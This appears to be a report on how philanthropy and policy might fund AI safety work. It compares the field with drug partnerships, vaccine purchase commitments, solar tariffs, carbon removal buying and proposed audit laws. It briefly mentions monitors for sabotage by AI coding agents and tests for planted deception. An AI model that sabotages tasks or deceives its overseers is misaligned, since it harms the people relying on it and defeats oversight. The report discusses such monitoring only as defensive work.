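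At the World Health Summit in Berlin in autumn 2026, Veronika von Messling, a senior official at Germany's research ministry, called PDPs "an amazingly good deal" but warned them that funders could no longer promise to sustain every good one. DNDi, MMV and GARDP, which develops antibiotics, had agreed in June to explore pooling their expertise and resources (GARDP, 2026). Mergers or shared services could save on administration, but DNDi spent only €8.0 million of its €52.9 million on fundraising and general management in 2025, so the savings can't make up for cuts of this size.

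### Access promises and empty clinics

PDPs say they build access into their projects from the beginning, according to World Health Summit's *Shaping the Global Health Architecture and Ending Diseases of Poverty*. This is hard for outsiders to check. For *Equitable Access and Product Development Partnerships*, ACTION searched PDPs' websites in May 2024 for access policies and examples of access. The TB Alliance scored eight points, although ACTION found no formal access policy. DNDi scored seven, MMV five, and two other PDPs zero.

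These scores mostly measure how much an organisation publishes. PATH, a large health nonprofit, got 17 points, most of them for pages of case studies, even though ACTION considered PATH's policies incomplete. But a missing policy is still a weakness, because a donor can't hold a PDP to unwritten terms. DNDi publishes model contracts that other organisations can copy. It also argues in *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) that governments should attach access terms to their own research money, as the 2025 agreement requires for pandemic products.

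Even a low-priced drug won't reach patients unless health ministries approve it, order it and train people to diagnose the disease. In an interview for Health Policy Watch's *Eight New Treatments For World's Most Neglected Diseases*, Bernard Pécoul, then DNDi's director, admitted that DNDi hadn't had the capacity to deal with access properly. This makes the 2025 cuts worrying, since they fell hardest on the work of getting approved drugs to patients. PATH also blames unpredictable public purchasing, which no research nonprofit can fix alone.

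### AI safety work that nobody buys

Unlike patients with neglected diseases, AI developers could afford to pay for what they need. But if a method for aligning very capable models would help all developers, each has a reason to let a rival pay for it.

| AI safety work | Who benefits | Who would pay without donors | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that stops a company's chatbot leaking customer data | That company and its customers | The company | An ordinary product |
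| Tools for finding out why a model makes mistakes | Its developer, and later its users | Developers, if the tools improve their products | An ordinary product with wider benefits |
| Independent safety tests of freely downloadable models | Anyone those models might affect | Hardly anyone | A neglected-disease drug |
| Alignment methods for models much stronger than today's | Every developer and the public | Developers, but probably too little | A neglected-disease drug |
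| Ways to verify an international limit on AI chips | Most countries | Hardly anyone until governments agree on a limit | A vaccine for an epidemic that hasn't started |

The work that needs nonprofit funding can also change. Developers already pay for alignment research that makes their models more reliable, because unreliable models lose customers. They neglect other work, such as methods that make a model slower or findings that would help competitors. Before funding a nonprofit, a donor should check that a company hasn't since found customers for the same work. Governments could also create customers through rules or purchase commitments, and a company might then do the work.

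### Research groups and managed portfolios

AI safety already has capable nonprofits, but most of those in this report are more like the laboratories a PDP hires than like a PDP. METR and Transluce test AI models with their own staff. Timaeus pursues one line of research on how neural networks develop. A group built around one method would find it very hard to conclude that the method doesn't work, because its staff would lose their jobs and their reputation for choosing well.

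Grantmakers usually manage their portfolios loosely. Coefficient Giving can decline to renew a grant, but it can't normally tell one grantee to stop and another to take over the code. A PDP can, because it chooses the target and writes the contracts. The money for such a portfolio exists, since Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution would have paid for more than two and a half years of DNDi's work at its 2025 level.

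A safety portfolio would start with a target profile. For a tool that watches AI coding agents for sabotage, it might require that the tool:

- catches at least 90% of sabotage attempts that testers have planted;
- raises no more than one false alarm in 1,000 harmless tasks;
- adds less than 5% to the cost of running the agent;
- works on models from at least three developers;
- remains available to nonprofits and public bodies if a company buys the team that built it.

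The portfolio's managers could pay five teams to try different approaches, test them all on the same hidden examples after four months, and keep paying only the best two. Researchers on the other three teams could join the two that remain, so they could admit failure without losing their jobs. The contracts would let the remaining teams use the code and results from all five.

### How much stopping rules are worth

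Suppose a donor has $10 million for projects that cost $2 million each, and one in five would succeed. Five full grants would produce one success on average. Now suppose the managers can test each project after spending the first $400,000. The test passes 90% of the projects that would succeed and 25% of those that would fail. Overall, it passes

(0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 25%) = 38%

of projects, so the average project costs $0.4 million + 38% × $1.6 million = $1.0 million. The donor can start about ten projects instead of five, and 18% of them will both pass the test and succeed.

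| How the donor spends $10 million | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| Five full grants | 1.0 |
| Staged projects with a good test | 1.8 |
| The same, with 15% spent on fundraising and administration | 1.5 |
| The same overheads, but with a poor test | 0.8 |

The 15% is about what DNDi spends. The poor test passes 60% of the projects that would succeed and 50% of those that would fail. Managers using this test stop projects almost at random, and the donor would do better with ordinary grants.

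Drug developers can measure whether a parasite is gone, but AI safety researchers have comparable tests for only some of their work. Stopping rules would suit monitoring tools, methods for detecting deception that testers have planted, and chip verification, where a trial can show clearly that a prototype fails. They would suit theoretical alignment research much less, because a promising theory may have nothing to test for years and researchers can't run trials on AI systems that don't exist yet.

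Ordinary grantmakers could get some of the benefit by paying in stages and publishing the test in advance. A managed portfolio adds most when several teams share a goal and can learn from each other's failures. It also concentrates power in its managers. If they misunderstand the problem, they can set the wrong target and close the projects that would have proved them wrong. Donors should therefore leave some money outside the portfolio, including some for researchers whose projects the managers have stopped.

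Once a tool works, the portfolio would also need money to adapt it to each new generation of models and help developers install it. A donor could set aside a fixed share of the budget for this at the start, perhaps 15%, and bar the managers from spending it on new research. Otherwise, a funding cut could leave AI safety with tools that passed every test but that no developer uses.

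## Who pays: policy-created demand and AI safety's missing market

A donor who wants developers to use a safety tool can pay for the research behind it or for the finished product. Economists call these push and pull funding. A push funder chooses a team and pays before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, as donors to a product development partnership do. A pull funder promises to pay whoever delivers a product that meets a set standard, and keeps the money if nobody does.

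Researchers usually know more than a donor about their chances of success, so push funders often back the wrong projects. Pull funding leaves that judgement to the people who will lose money if they are wrong. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) still treats pull funding as a supplement to push funding rather than a replacement.

### Why the buyers are missing

Suppose an AI model has a flaw with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, mostly to people who have never dealt with its developer. The expected damage is $10 million. An outside test that costs $2 million would halve the risk, so it is worth $5 million to society. But if the developer expects to bear only 10% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the test is worth just $0.5 million to the developer, so the developer won't buy it.

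The developer would buy the test if it had to bear at least 40% of the damage (2 / 5). A liability law could raise the developer's share to that level, although no company can pay out more than it owns. A subsidy of $1.5 million would also be enough, or a government could require the test.

### How governments created a market for solar power

Clean energy companies had the same problem, since coal plants didn't pay for the harm their emissions caused. In 2000, Germany passed a law that made grid companies buy solar electricity at a fixed price, far above the market rate, for twenty years. Households and businesses covered the cost through their electricity bills. This arrangement, called a feed-in tariff, is pull funding because solar panel owners are paid only for the electricity their panels produce.

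Other countries introduced tariffs too, manufacturers built much larger factories, and the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s. Panel prices have tended to fall by about 20% each time the total capacity ever made doubles, so ten doublings would cut the price by 89% (1 − 0.8^10). China's factory subsidies and decades of government-funded research also contributed to the fall. Solar was still a risky investment despite guaranteed demand, and falling prices helped ruin many of the start-ups in the first clean-technology boom.

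Demand that depends on policy can also disappear. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered long-term tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories. In July 2025, Congress cut many of them short. The credit for buying a new electric car ended that September, and wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for theirs. Sunnova, a large home solar company, filed for bankruptcy in June 2025, while Congress was still debating the cuts. It also had heavy debts and faced high interest rates, so its failure is weak evidence of the cuts' effects.

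Breakthrough Energy Ventures tries to protect itself against a change of government by backing products that can eventually win on price. That is sensible, but solar power would have looked hopeless by that standard in 2000. It became cheap because governments paid for panels while they were still expensive.

### A promise to buy vaccines

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. This was the first advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a product that doesn't exist yet or isn't made at scale. Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped design it.

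The commitment was meant to solve a bargaining problem. Once a manufacturer has built a vaccine factory, buyers can push the price down to little more than the cost of each dose, and the manufacturer never recovers what it spent on the factory. A company that expects this will build a small factory or none at all. The donors therefore fixed the terms in advance:

1. A manufacturer signed a ten-year contract to supply a certain number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each.
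2. It earned a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the projected need, which was 200 million doses a year.
3. It received that money as an extra $3.50 on each early dose until its share ran out.

In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the need, so each could earn $225 million in top-ups. For each company, the top-ups would cover about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million in its contract, and raise the average price to $4.25 a dose.

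Tying the money to capacity was important because, as Kremer and colleagues explain, a sole supplier offered only a subsidy per dose could have kept its factory small and still collected the whole fund, just more slowly. The companies also had to believe that the donors would pay. According to *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2025), the World Bank held the donors' contributions and put their pledges on its own balance sheet.

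### The dispute over what the commitment achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had the vaccine, and manufacturers were supplying enough for more than 50 million children a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine had saved about 700,000 lives by 2020. They acknowledge that this figure measures the vaccine's effect, and that they have no valid way to know what would have happened without the commitment.

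Their best evidence is a comparison of the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the vaccine alliance, supported over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If it had grown at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised. But the comparison covers only two vaccines, and countries may have wanted one more than the other.

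The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so poor countries needed an affordable price rather than a new vaccine. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the AMC money. They expanded production only as far as their contracts required, and shortages from 2012 to 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF estimates that 26 million children were born without access to it as a result.

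MSF also thinks the donors overpaid. Kremer and colleagues reply that paying too little would have been a far worse mistake. In one of their calculations, a price of $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that manufacturers would refuse to take part. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both companies kept supplying the vaccine at $2.90.

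Gavi's final evaluation supports parts of both accounts. It found no evidence that the commitment had sped up the development of new vaccines, and judged it relatively ineffective at creating price competition. But it concluded that the commitment had increased supply and probably raised coverage above that of other vaccines, though demand might have been high anyway.

The pneumococcal vaccine commitment did more to get factories built than to get vaccines invented. Kremer and colleagues think a commitment could do more good for a product that is further from ready, but the pneumococcal results aren't enough to tell. For AI safety, the evidence is stronger for using a commitment to help developers adopt a tool that nearly works than for using one to get a new alignment method invented.

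### A guarantee for contraceptive implants

A volume guarantee is simpler. The funder agrees to pay for the shortfall if other buyers order less than a set amount, but adds nothing to the price.

In January 2013, Bayer cut the price of its contraceptive implant for poorer countries from $18 to $8.50. In return, the Gates Foundation and other funders guaranteed orders for at least 27 million implants over six years, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Guaranteed Impact*. Those orders were worth about $230 million. If buyers had ordered only 20 million, the funders would have owed Bayer about $60 million for the other 7 million.

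Merck signed a similar deal that May. The two deals together guaranteed almost three times the previous global demand. They were backed by $340 million in commitments, including $120 million from the Gates Foundation. "We were sweating," said Natalie Revelle, who led the work at the foundation.

Orders exceeded every forecast. *Scaling Up Access to Implants* (Braun and Grever, 2020) reports that yearly purchases for the 69 poorest countries rose from 3.9 million in 2012 to 10.8 million in 2018. In 2018, orders for Merck's newer implant were more than four times the agreed threshold, according to Global Health Progress' *IMPLANON Access Initiative*. A guarantee costs the funder nothing when orders stay above the threshold.

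Braun and Grever estimate savings of more than $500 million compared with the old price. That figure overstates what donors saved, because they wouldn't have bought nearly as many implants at $18. It is also hard to say how much of the growth the guarantee caused. Demand was already rising before 2012, and governments and donors launched a large family planning campaign that year. The people Braun and Grever interviewed said too much was happening at once to trace clear causes.

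The low price had a drawback too. One manufacturer's representative said the thin profit margin made it hard to persuade the company to invest in more production. When implants seemed likely to run short again, the Gates Foundation was reluctant to offer another guarantee because it feared suppliers would start demanding guarantees for things they would have done anyway. Instead, it helped a Chinese competitor meet international quality standards.

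### Carbon removal and its corporate customers

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers that includes Stripe, Google and Shopify, copied the vaccine commitment in 2022. It promised to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030 from companies that take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently. *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that Frontier has raised its total commitment to $1.8 billion. Anthropic is one of the buyers.

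Frontier uses both push and pull funding. It pays some young companies in advance, but most of its money goes into contracts that pay only when a company delivers. These contracts protect the buyers if suppliers don't deliver. By October 2026, Frontier had contracted 1,835,427 tonnes of carbon removal for $679 million, or about $370 a tonne, according to Frontier's *Progress* (2026). Suppliers had delivered 91,837 of those tonnes, or 5%.

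Most of the contracts run for years, and about two-thirds of the deliveries came in the past year, so this figure isn't a failure rate. But Frontier's *Annual Update 2025* (2026) reports that many companies delivered late or fell short in 2025. Some had trouble keeping equipment working as they scaled up, and others had to wait for storage sites to open.

Some evidence suggests that Frontier's purchases were additional. By the end of 2024, Frontier had been the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies it paid in advance, according to its *Annual Update 2024* (2025). Being first doesn't prove that no one else would have bought, but it is a better sign than joining a crowded market. Since 2022, more than 350 other companies have started buying carbon removal.

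Solar power found ordinary customers once it became cheap because people already wanted electricity. But hardly anyone would pay even $50 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide unless a law or a public promise gave them a reason to. Frontier estimates that removing a billion tonnes or more a year would take hundreds of billions of dollars in annual purchases, far more than voluntary buyers will spend. Frontier now requires every new deal to have a plausible path to demand backed by government policy.

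AI safety has products of both kinds. A monitoring tool that catches a coding agent's mistakes resembles solar power, because businesses will want it once it is cheap and reliable. A donor can subsidise it for a few years and then stop. A test for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon resembles carbon removal, because the donor has to keep paying or help bring about a law that makes somebody else pay.

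### Who buys AI safety products in late 2026

Businesses that use AI have the clearest reason to buy, because they suffer directly if an attacker tricks their chatbot or steals their data. This is also the market where established security firms have been buying start-ups.

AI developers buy tests as well, but they largely decide for themselves what to test and whom to hire.

Insurers could increase the pressure to test AI agents by refusing to cover any that haven't passed. The AI Underwriting Company's standards are an early attempt at this. Their influence is limited, though, as long as businesses can go without insurance. Insurers also care mainly about losses they might have to pay for, and no policy would cover a catastrophe that bankrupted the insurer.

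Governments are buying mostly for security. A US executive order of June 2026 directed the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help other agencies get security tools, but left reviews of advanced AI models voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Government purchasing therefore helps security companies, which already have the most customers of any AI safety companies.

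### What the law will require

Illinois was the first US state to make AI developers pay for independent audits. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. California and New York have no such requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). New York's legislature passed one, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

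The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would create two kinds of demand:

- **Annual audits.** Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire an outside auditor to check that they follow their own safety plans.
- **Continuing assessment.** Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation". It would judge whether the safety plan is good enough, and report at least every six months.

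The bill went to House committees the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

A rival Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run the tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That might make AI safer while creating far fewer customers for testing companies. A donor who wants safe models should be happy with either bill, but an investor in a testing company might be unhappy with this one.

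The EU's AI Act puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Companies can do many of the required checks themselves, so the duties may create more demand for compliance software than for outside examiners.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What developers must buy | Earliest date |
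|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Signed | A yearly outside audit | January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, audits | Bill in committee | A yearly outside audit | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | Bill in committee | Continuing outside assessment | One year after the first suitable licence |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Nothing, since the government runs the tests | Unknown |
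| EU high-risk duties | Postponed | Often nothing from outsiders | December 2027 |
| US executive order | In force | Nothing, since reviews are voluntary | – |

None of these rules requires a developer to hire an outside examiner in 2027, and a federal law could delay the first audits. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on auditing, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law as one of its targets. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, Illinois's January 2028 audits might never happen, and the first federal ones wouldn't be due until July 2028. AI safety companies that plan around these dates face the same political risk as the clean energy firms that planned around tax credits.

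The new market may also be too small for venture capital. If eight developers each paid $3 million a year for an audit, the auditors' combined revenue would be $24 million. The independence rules would also restrict sales of shares. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same rule in Illinois. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, so Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic while Anthropic keeps its shares. These rules also rule out one of the most likely exits, a sale to an AI developer, because the testing company could no longer audit the buyer's models and the buyer's rivals would hardly want to open their systems to it. A nonprofit, or a company that repays its investors from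 revenue, may suit this work better.

### A top-up for a safety test

A donor could create demand sooner than the law will. Suppose a safety test costs $5 million to build and almost nothing to run. Ten developers would each pay $0.2 million for it, or $2 million in total, so no company builds it. If a donor promises to add $0.3 million to each purchase, the builder receives $0.5 million per sale and recovers its $5 million after ten sales. The donor pays $3 million in total, and only if the test is built and developers buy it.

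The promise has to be larger if the test might not work. If the test has a 50% chance of working, the builder needs to receive $10 million when it works to make up for the times it doesn't, so the top-up rises to $0.8 million per purchase. The donor then has a 50% chance of paying $8 million, for an expected cost of $4 million. A $4 million upfront grant would have the same expected cost, because the builder could expect to earn the other $1 million from sales.

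The grant and the top-up differ when the builder knows its chances are poor. A team that privately puts its chance of success at 20% would expect to lose $3 million under the top-up, because the test costs $5 million to build and a 20% chance of earning $10 million is worth $2 million. With the grant, it would expect to lose only $0.6 million, so it might go ahead if it wanted to do the research anyway. The top-up therefore deters weak teams more. But a good team with no savings would also have to turn it down unless investors lent it the money, so a donor could pay for a prototype with a small grant and save the top-up for the finished test.

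The builder also risks having too few customers. If only six developers bought the original test, the builder would receive $3 million and lose $2 million. Under a volume guarantee, the donor would cover that loss by paying the full $0.5 million for each of the four missing purchases. The donor's total cost would rise from $3 million to $3.8 million. In return, the donor could ask the builder to run the test for free on openly available models, which have no developer willing to pay.

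### When nobody can specify a good test

Vaccine donors could write down what they wanted, and the World Health Organization could check whether a vaccine met the standard. AI safety donors often can't do this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

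Suppose another company can build a superficial test for $1 million that meets the donor's written requirements but misses most dangerous behaviour. If ten developers buy it, the donor spends $3 million and the company receives the same $5 million, making a $4 million profit, while the builder of the good test only breaks even.

Customers' own payments normally provide some protection against this. In the vaccine programme, countries paid part of the cost, and Kremer and colleagues say such payments can stop donors from subsidising a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants. With a safety test, the developer's $0.2 million may show only that the developer wants a certificate, and it might prefer the superficial test because that test finds so little.

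The Illinois law partly avoids the problem because auditors only check whether a developer has followed its own published safety plan, though this means a developer with a weak plan can pass easily. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is much closer to what the public needs to know, but two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

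### When the developer chooses its examiner

A good test is of little use if developers can choose a lenient examiner. For example, a strict examiner might find a serious problem in eight models out of ten, and a lenient one in only two. If each finding costs a developer $5 million in delays, the developer can expect to lose $4 million with the strict examiner and $1 million with the lenient one. The $3 million difference is far larger than the price of the test, so every developer has a financial reason to choose the lenient examiner. A donor who subsidises each purchase would then be paying to spread lenient examinations.

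Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act let the developer choose and pay its examiner. The federal bill says the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants the job again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The licensed verifiers would face stronger checks. They would have to send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, and could lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would also shield them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That might persuade small nonprofits to take on the work, though it would remove one of their main reasons to be careful.

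Fathom, which supports the bill, expects competition between licensed verifiers to improve their methods. Competition would make verifiers stricter if the government rewarded those that found the most hidden flaws, but it could just as easily make them more lenient if developers choose which verifier to use.

A donor paying for tests can set better terms than either law. The donor could approve several examiners, assign one to each developer at random and pay them all the same fee. It could also plant known flaws in some of the models and stop using examiners who miss too many. Some developers would refuse these terms, and a donor can't force them to accept. But the donor could publish the names of those that accepted, which would put some pressure on the rest until the law can require them to join.

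## When the funded company may add to the danger

A lenient safety test can be worse than no test, because its certificate may help a developer release a dangerous model. A disappointing climate or health investment usually does too little good, but the enterprise impact of other AI companies can also be negative, and an investor who helps a harmful company grow adds to the harm.

An investment can speed up AI development, which leaves less time to make advanced systems safe. For example, a tool that shows engineers why a model makes mistakes can also help them train a more capable model. An investment can also make unsafe systems easier to sell. If a start-up sells a filter that blocks a chatbot's worst answers, a bank that would have waited for a better model might deploy the chatbot now, despite the faults the filter misses. A respected funder can also improve a risky company's reputation,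 which may make it easier for the company to hire researchers or reassure regulators, even if it never needed the funder's money.

Grants can do harm in the same ways. The best-known case in AI began with a grant to a nonprofit.

### Hospitals, microloans and biofuels

Climate and health investors have caused harm too. A biofuel can emit more carbon than the petrol it replaces if growers clear forest to plant the crop. "AssetInc", which Acumen backed, left some of its poor customers worse off.

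Small loans to poor people attracted both impact and commercial investors in the 2000s. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, lenders competed so hard that many households borrowed from several at once. SKS Microfinance, one of the largest, raised about $350 million on the stock market in August 2010. That October, after reports that indebted borrowers had killed themselves, the state government restricted the lenders, and repayments collapsed. A group of investors launched principles for responsible lending the next year, but the rules that bound every lender came from India's central bank. An investor who had persuaded one lender to slow down might have left its customers to the others, and AI investors face the same difficulty.

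The Gates Foundation committed $100 million to a hospital fund run by Abraaj, a Dubai investment firm. In 2017, investors hired forensic accountants because they couldn't tell where some of the money had gone. Abraaj collapsed in 2018, and the American firm TPG took over the fund. In 2020, leaked messages appeared to show managers at one of the fund's hospitals, in Nairobi, pressing staff to admit more patients and delay discharges. The hospital's chief executive stepped aside during an investigation. Accountants who can trace missing money are less likely to notice that a hospital is delaying discharges to meet a revenue target.

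Impact investments in other fields have also done harm, but that harm fell on particular borrowers and patients, and regulators or new owners could step in afterwards. AI safety donors worry most about harm that would fall on everyone and that nobody could reverse.

### A board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and agreed to oversee its safety and governance work jointly with another director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, a leading developer would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations working only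 to reduce risk.

Karnofsky had real access to OpenAI. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, and in early 2018 OpenAI named him as one of four directors.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would judge the grant by whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk. People who know what Karnofsky did on the board have said that legal restrictions stop them from describing it, so outsiders can't answer the first question. Later events make it harder to answer yes to the second. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. In 2021, seven former employees founded Anthropic, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Karnofsky may still have made OpenAI more careful, but a quarter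 of the board's votes didn't secure lasting control.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected to the endorsement more than the money. He argued that if the sum didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must have been getting a leading safety funder's approval instead. By his count, the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

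Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway and would probably have raised its next round sooner. That is a good answer to the charge of acceleration, but not to Hoffman. The less OpenAI needed the money, the more of the grant's effect must have come through the board seat and the endorsement.

### Tallinn's money in DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, started investing in AI companies because he feared the technology. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). Displacing other investors' money normally counts against an impact investor, but Tallinn intended it. By replacing an indifferent shareholder, he would give the company a more careful owner without giving it extra money to speed it up, though the plan works only if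 owners can influence the company.

Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board, but his fund ended up with about 1% of the company, so he could hardly have prevented its sale to Google in 2014. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He didn't take a board seat but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety specialist at Open Philanthropy. He had doubts from the start because another developer meant "proliferation," as he put it, and could intensify the competition.

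By 2023, Tallinn thought his plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other developers he had funded wouldn't sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered it the most safety-conscious developer he had seen, and said it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, to work on safety. But he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems.

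Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz became a board observer, who can attend meetings but can't vote.

### Second-hand shares for three foundations

In March 2024, the Ford Foundation agreed to buy $5 million of Anthropic shares. Omidyar Network took $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation took $1 million. The seller was the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was selling $884 million worth, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The foundations' $7.5 million went to FTX's estate, not Anthropic, so it could neither speed up Anthropic's research by funding it nor pay for safety work. The purchase could affect Anthropic only through influence or reputation.

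The foundations had little formal influence. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that they signed no side letters of the kind the Gates Foundation uses. They hoped to talk regularly with Anthropic, though Mike Kubzansky, Omidyar Network's chief executive, said, "We're under no illusions." They mainly asked that workers have a say when businesses introduce AI.

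Omidyar Network (2024) hoped that mission-aligned shareholders, even with a small stake, would help protect Anthropic's priorities. It also praised the trust that oversees some seats on Anthropic's board for creating a buffer against investors' influence. But that buffer also limits investors who want more safety.

All three foundations recognised that their names could contribute to impact washing if Anthropic failed to live up to its values, and each said it was prepared to sell its shares in that case. Selling would take no money from Anthropic, since another investor would buy the shares. Publicly explaining the sale could do more, because it would withdraw the foundation's endorsement. Some other foundations declined to take part because Anthropic already had so much money.

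| Funder and company | Money | Formal influence | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, OpenAI | $30m grant | One of four board seats in 2018 | OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and safety-minded staff left |
| Tallinn, DeepMind | About 1% of the company | A board seat | Google bought the company |
| Tallinn, Anthropic | Led a $124m round | No seat of his own | Anthropic didn't sign the 2023 pause letter |
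| Moskovitz and Tuna, Anthropic | Undisclosed early stake | A non-voting observer | Moskovitz now says Anthropic should slow down |
| Three foundations, Anthropic | $7.5m of existing shares | None | Anthropic became a public company |

A funder can influence a company informally, and both may prefer not to talk about it. Still, there is no public example of a funder using one of these stakes to stop or delay a model.

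### Profits to give away

The returns are much easier to see. Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*). That is 600 times the $30 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give in 2026. Even if the reported figure were ten times too high, the stake could pay for decades of grants at that level.

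Tallinn has defended investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders can easily find other investors, so his refusal to invest wouldn't stop them. He also gives more when he is richer, and his AI shares should be worth most when AI is advancing quickly and safety work is most urgent. He concedes that the plan works badly if AI advances very fast, because he can't easily sell shares in private companies.

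Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has partly solved that problem. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that most holders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, which takes them to May 2027. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher that year. If that forecast is right, a fortune from a 2021 investment will become available only just in time.

Much larger sums depend on the same share price. Canelakes puts Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and the company's matching contributions at about $144 billion, based on a share price of $87.64. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity, but the company's filing describes those pledges as "voluntary, revocable". Donors to AI safety can't count on most of this money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might support traditional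 nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, and gives AI's effect on jobs as an example.

### A careful developer at the front

Anthropic and its supporters argue that the world is safer with a careful company among the leading developers, because such a company can discover safer methods that rivals may copy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety". Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI development to driving. He said developers used to drive at 60 miles an hour and could now drive at 200, but Anthropic might choose 90 and spend the rest of its capacity on building the model in the right way.

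The analogy also illustrates the critics' objection, since driving at 90 is still faster than driving at 60. If other companies speed up whenever Anthropic gets close to them, the competition it creates could outweigh its caution.

This argument became a public dispute in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on letting AI autonomously build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

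Some of Anthropic's first backers also want it to slow down. Moskovitz told The New York Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing" (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He said that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should stop racing. In December, Tallinn told the BBC that training AI models "needs to stop" (reported in Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

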